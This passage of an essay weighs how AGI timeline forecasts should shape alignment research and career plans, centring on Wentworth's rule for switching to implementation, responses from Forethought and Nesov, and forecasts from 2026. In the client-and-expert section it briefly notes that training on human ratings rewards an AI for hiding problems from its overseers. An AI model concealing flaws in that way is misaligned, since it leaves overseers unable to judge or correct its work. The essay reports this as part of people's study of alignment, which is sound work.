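A commenter under Campos's essay objected to planning around a single date. The commenter argued that moving one's median by two years changes the probability of AGI by any particular date by only a few percentage points, so a risky plan that looks good for 2030 may look bad after counting the harm it would do if AGI came later. Campos agreed that large funders should consider the full range of dates, but thought this was too demanding for individuals, who should aim to solve their part of the problem by a particular year.

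Oscar Delaney offers a sensible way to choose that year in *What timelines to act on*. He suggests that people at leading AI companies or in key government jobs should concentrate on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all have the same forecast. This partly supports Wentworth, because a student who learns that AGI is slightly more likely to arrive in three years usually can't do much about it by then.

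Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor at Forethought make a similar distinction between kinds of resources in a January 2026 note. They compare how much good people could do if AI research were fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each date is. They think work to prevent an AI takeover does the most good if automation is 2 to 10 years away. Within that range, direct work suits shorter timelines because experienced people can start immediately, and funding suits longer ones because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well until new organizations and researchers are ready. Work to improve the future if humanity avoids a takeover, such as preventing AI-enabled coups, probably does the most good if automation is more than 10 years away.

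Political work can take even longer to produce results. MacAskill and Taylor think that supporting candidates for state or junior national office is more valuable if automation comes in 2035 or 2045, because the winners will have time to reach more powerful positions. This fits Wentworth's reasoning but not his 5-year figure. If a political career takes 15 years to produce results, whether AGI arrives in 10 years or 30 should affect the decision to support it.

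MacAskill and Taylor describe their work as a rough research note, with methods and conclusions they are less confident in than usual. They separately estimated how good the future would be if humanity avoided a takeover. Taylor's estimate was 29% higher for 2035 than for 2027, and MacAskill's was 54% higher. But Taylor's 2035 estimate was about four times MacAskill's, mainly because she was much more optimistic that people with good enough values would have power. They say they could easily have ranked 2027 highest if they had made the estimates on another day. Their distinction between kinds of work is more useful than their exact ranges, which are too uncertain to plan a career around.

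### Whether a good plan needs a forecast

PauseAI US protests and lobbies for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI. Its leader argues that the danger has been clear enough for years, and that an intervention is too fragile if every small change in AGI forecasts affects it. She has seen people abandon projects that might peak in 2029, spend months looking for something faster, and end up with a worse one. She thinks they forget that a project can do good before it peaks, and that AGI may well arrive later than their median date.

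Her complaint about abandoned projects is a good one, and Ord's arithmetic supports it. But one reply listed several decisions for which it still matters when AGI arrives. The date affects whether the current US administration will make the most important choices about AI, and whether the people making them will remember what anyone said in 2025. It also affects whether someone should go to graduate school, when philanthropists should spend their money, and how useful research on today's models will be. The leader of PauseAI US accepted that planning a career is one of the better reasons to think about timelines. She mainly objected to using them to choose which interventions to support.

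Even a campaign with a fixed goal has to decide how fast to spend its money and what to prepare before a serious accident draws public attention. Another commenter agreed that people talk about timelines far too much, but thought the differences between 2, 5 and 20 years were large enough to change decisions, while much finer distinctions often weren't.

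## Wentworth's later plans and the arrival of short forecasts, 2023 to 2026

Wentworth's yearly updates to his plan show how he applied his rule as AI improved. In the 2023 version of *The Plan*, he repeated that timelines would have to fall to around 18 to 24 months before he changed strategy much. He compared alignment researchers to engineers in 1600 who want to build a mile-high tower as soon as possible. He argued that the engineers would do best to spend most of their time studying materials and structures, and start on the tower only near the end.

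He also wrote that ideally "someone is working on slapping things together at any given time" in case time runs out, though this shouldn't be the field's main focus. This point, which the 2022 post lacks, partly answers the worry that nobody would be ready for a sudden takeoff.

### The client and the expert

A standard hope in the field is that AI will do much of the alignment research. Wentworth argued in 2023 that people's ability to hand this work to AI is limited mainly by their own understanding of alignment. He illustrated this with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains for a minute why this is impossible, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

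A more skilled expert would hardly help, because the client doesn't know enough to ask for something sensible or recognize a bad answer. Wentworth thinks people who ask an AI to solve alignment are in the client's position, so a small gain in their understanding will improve the result more than a small gain in the AI's skill. He added that training on human ratings makes this worse, because it rewards an AI for hiding problems from people who don't know what to look for.

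The analogy works best where nobody can easily check the answer. Some alignment work can be checked, just as a client who can't prove a theorem can still use software to verify someone else's proof. Wentworth would reply that the dangerous problems are the ones people fail to notice, and that checking against a known standard won't catch them.

If he is right, this is another reason to ignore the date of AGI, because someone who expects it in three years and plans to rely on AIs to do the research needs much the same foundations as someone who expects it in thirty.

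### A failed rush to build a product

In late 2023 Wentworth and Lorell tried to put their theory of natural latents into practice. A natural latent is a variable that an observer could work out from any of several parts of a system, and that accounts for what those parts have in common. For example, an observer could get roughly the same figure for the energy of a gas from any of many small regions of it, and once they knew that figure, looking at one region would tell them almost nothing more about a distant one. Wentworth expects different minds to converge on such variables.

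The product was an image editor. The two planned to find natural latents inside a standard image-generating network and let users change them, hoping that the edits would match human concepts better than edits made with existing tools. They tried the easiest and hackiest approach at each step. After three to four months the editor did not work very well, and they had learned little from the failure. Wentworth called the project "a pretty major mistake".

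A commenter asked about an earlier experiment that Wentworth had described as a success. Wentworth answered that the results of the two experiments were about equally good. In the earlier one, which used a small network trained on handwritten digits, he had counted any natural-looking change as a success. This time he wanted to make a change as specific as moving one person's head.

The attempt is only weak evidence about the 18-month figure. An image editor is not an alignment method, nobody had to persuade an AI company to deploy it, and the two deliberately skipped the slow iteration of a normal project. Failure after four months is compatible with success after 18, and even with the real expectation Wentworth gave in 2023, which was less than 12 months.

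The failure is more troubling for his fallback plan of slapping something together when time runs out, because that work would also be rushed. He and Lorell rushed a harmless product with no deadline and couldn't learn much from the result. A crash program would have more people and could use methods that already work, but it might have just as much trouble learning from its failures.

### Two branches, and a plan that stayed the same

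At the end of 2024, Wentworth gave two timelines. OpenAI had recently presented o1 and o3, models that reason at length before they answer, and his timelines depended on whether such models would reach criticality, the point at which AI can improve itself without human help and in more than narrow ways. He guessed that they wouldn't and that the excitement was overblown. In that case, AGI probably needed one more advance on the scale of the transformer and was about 10 years away. If he was wrong, criticality was more like 2 to 3 years away.

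In 2021 he had given his plan a better than even chance of working in time, but he now put the chance of a good outcome "definitely below 50%". He didn't blame shorter timelines. He had largely given up hope that alignment would soon become a field with shared foundations, which would have sped up everyone's work. He and Lorell decided to do more of the work themselves, and estimated that they would need to be three to four times as productive to be basically on track. So the biggest change in his strategy during these years came from his opinion of the field, which fits his claim that other facts matter more than when AGI arrives.

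Wentworth's shorter branch was just outside the 18-to-24-month threshold when he wrote. Counted from the end of 2024, it ends between December 2026 and December 2027, so a year later it was inside the threshold or very close to it.

Wentworth also thought that if the excitement was overblown, another AI winter, a collapse of interest and funding, was likely within a year or so. No winter came. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose he gave a 60% chance that the excitement was overblown, with a 70% chance of a winter if it was and 10% if it wasn't. The absence of a winter should then have cut the 60% to about 33%. A commenter suggested another possibility, that progress might continue while criticality was still about five years away.

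In the 2025 update of *The Plan*, Wentworth accepted that on short timelines people will have to hand some work to AI, but he expected them to be limited mostly by their own understanding, for example in telling slop from real progress. He and Lorell therefore planned to continue foundational work "until very late in the game". They had moved on from natural latents to looking for the next "foothold" on abstraction, a search he called wide open and very exploratory.

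The commenter who suggested five years also asked how Wentworth's timelines had changed since 2024. Wentworth had not replied by June 2026, so the two branches are still the best guide to his view.

"Very late" is a much vaguer threshold than 18 months. In 2022, a short timeline was a reason for researchers to switch to implementation. By 2025, Wentworth treated it as a reason to rely on AI, which he thinks requires the same foundations as before. His choice of research therefore barely depends on the date, but it is also hard to know what evidence would persuade him to switch.

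The case for staying also depends on how much the foundational work is achieving, and some readers doubted it was enough. One thought Wentworth was generalizing from too few examples and had made little progress compared with how close he believed he was. Another thought he and Lorell understood some toy cases a bit better but still had most of the conceptual work to do. If those readers are right, another year of theory is worth less than he assumes, and a researcher should switch earlier.

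### What people can leave to AI

Nesov's argument in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, from April 2025, starts from the need to choose which lines of work AI should continue once it can do alignment research. People can direct it well only toward problems they have already described clearly. If nobody has worked on the theory of agents, they will have to rely more on the AI's judgment about it. Each partial advance improves the instructions they can give, even in an area where human researchers alone would need decades to produce anything practical. Nesov thinks this applies especially to the theory of agents and decisions, since interpretability and methods of controlling language models are more likely to have uses soon.

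Wentworth and Nesov both want more human understanding, Wentworth so that people can judge what the AI produces and Nesov so that they can tell the AI what to do. Both reasons favor theory even if AGI is close.

Commenters questioned whether anyone would actually direct AI toward such work. One expected the leaders of AI companies to make that decision, and advised theorists to build credibility with them. Another replied that outsiders can buy access to models almost as good as the best and use them for their own research. A third pointed out that companies might stop selling their strongest models, and that if progress accelerates, a 90-day lag could mean a gap as large as the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4. A theorist who relies on Nesov's argument therefore needs a way to get access to good models and enough computing power at the right time.

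Researchers at Forethought start instead from what people can't leave to AI. They expect AI to increase the capacity for research on AI strategy a hundredfold, perhaps in about five years, and advise people to concentrate on questions they must answer before then. They would postpone much of the work on aligning superintelligent AI. Their argument makes the order of work important in a way that Nesov's doesn't. An unfinished theory may later help AI systems that do research, but if those systems could easily have produced it themselves, its author would have done better to work on something people needed sooner.

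They make an exception for basic concepts, because AI may learn to do research within an existing framework before it can devise a new one. Recent tests give this some support. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although they are strong at coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers.

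This suggests that a theorist can leave proofs to AI sooner than choosing definitions. Wentworth would probably welcome that division of labor, since he wrote in 2023 that inexperienced theorists go wrong mainly by using ad-hoc mathematical definitions.

One commenter accepted Forethought's reasoning but thought it should be one factor in choosing work rather than a filter. If there is a 50% chance that AI will do more than 100 times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, working on it now loses about half its value. At 90% it loses about nine-tenths. The best project of one kind is often more than twice as good as the best of another, so halving a project's value often leaves the choice unchanged. One of the Forethought piece's authors agreed with the arithmetic but thought the commenter underestimated how easy it would be to justify probabilities above 90%.

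The discount for Wentworth's kind of theory looks moderate as long as AI is poor at judgment, but it could grow quickly. AI companies are already trying out the handover. For *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic had language models work on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI that is smarter than its supervisors.

### The 2022 rule and the forecasts of late 2026

In 2022, Wentworth wrote that most people who estimated timelines were very confident that takeoff was more than 18 months away. That is no longer true, as several prominent forecasters expect something close to AGI before June 2028, 18 months from December 2026, or soon after.

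In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance that "Minimal AGI", his term for an AI that can do the kinds of mental work people can typically do, will arrive before 2028. In October, Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, expected AGI within two to three years.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

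Others expect a longer wait. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, defining it as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. *Monday AI Radar 18* reports that Toby Ord's 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from earlier in 2026, gives an intermediate forecast, with a chance of just under 30% that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028.

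The table converts these forecasts into rough chances by mid-2028. Where a forecaster gave no figure for that date, the calculation uses a constant yearly chance, as in the earlier worked example. Hassabis's two to three years is treated as a median, and Ord's range is assumed to leave a 10% chance on each side.

| Forecaster | Event | Rough chance by mid-2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | Minimal AGI | at least 65% |
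| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | over 50% |
| Hassabis | AGI | 29–41% |
| Alexander | AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | about 25% |
| Redwood Research | Full automation of AI research | about 20% |
| Ord | AI that transforms the world | about 5% |

If each event marked the start of takeoff, the first four forecasts would exceed the 20% threshold for switching to implementation. Redwood's would be at the threshold, and Ord's would be well below it.

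But Wentworth's rule concerns takeoff, and AI with typical human abilities need not start one, because it might do most office work for years without greatly speeding up AI research. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander separately forecasts the time between AGI and AI that clearly surpasses the best human minds in nine out of ten fields, putting 25% on less than a year and 50% on less than four years. If the length of this gap doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, the chance of AGI by 2027 followed by superhuman AI within a year is only about 6%. So Alexander's forecast supports implementation if takeoff begins with AGI, but it supports research if the rule is about AGI that quickly leads to something far stronger.

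The superhuman AI researcher is much closer to what Wentworth means by criticality, but it doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff either. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates when AI will automate AI research from whether progress will then keep accelerating. Sustained acceleration requires a feedback loop in which better models do more research, which produces better models, even with a fixed amount of computing power. He updated strongly toward early automation but only moderately toward sustained acceleration, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold research back.

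Both updates rest largely on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the speedup. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR thought much of that redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The forecasts based on the assessment are therefore less independent than they look.

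METR's public measurements point in the same direction. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and found that the length AI can complete with 50% success doubles about every 3.6 months. That length has reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. Another 18 months at that rate would multiply it by 32, to about 860 hours, or roughly five months of full-time work. That would cover a large part of many research projects, though not necessarily the parts that depend on judgment.

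Recent forecasts also show why Wentworth was right to restate his rule as a probability. In April, Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved his median for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that their timelines had shortened only slightly. Kokotajlo then gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, more than two years away, but by November he expected one in 2027. Someone who waited for his median to come within 18 months would have started too late, because an 18-month project begun in December 2026 ends in June 2028, after the AI was expected. If the yearly chance is constant, his August median already implied about a 35% chance within 18 months, well above the 20% bar.

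Tsvi argues in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* that AGI within 10 years is not extremely likely, and that people trying to reduce existential risk already put too much effort into plans for that case. Someone who accepts the short forecasts can still agree with part of this, because a field with thousands of hours to allocate doesn't have to spend them all planning for the most likely decade.

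AI may also have shortened the implementation time. Redwood Research expected that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed about half the time at fairly difficult software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, if the results were easy and cheap to check. If 12 of Wentworth's 18 months are programming, the other 6 are testing and deployment, and AI makes the programming ten times faster, implementation takes about 7 months. With the 20% bar, the median at which researchers should switch then falls from 4.7 years to 1.9.

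With those invented numbers, Hassabis's forecast of two to three years would again favor research, while the AI Futures forecast would still favor implementation. Forecasters have presumably already accounted for faster AI development in their dates, so the comparison doesn't need a second adjustment. But checking whether an alignment method works is difficult and expensive, and AI can't persuade a company to deploy the method by writing code. If testing and deployment take most of the 18 months, faster programming lowers the threshold much less.
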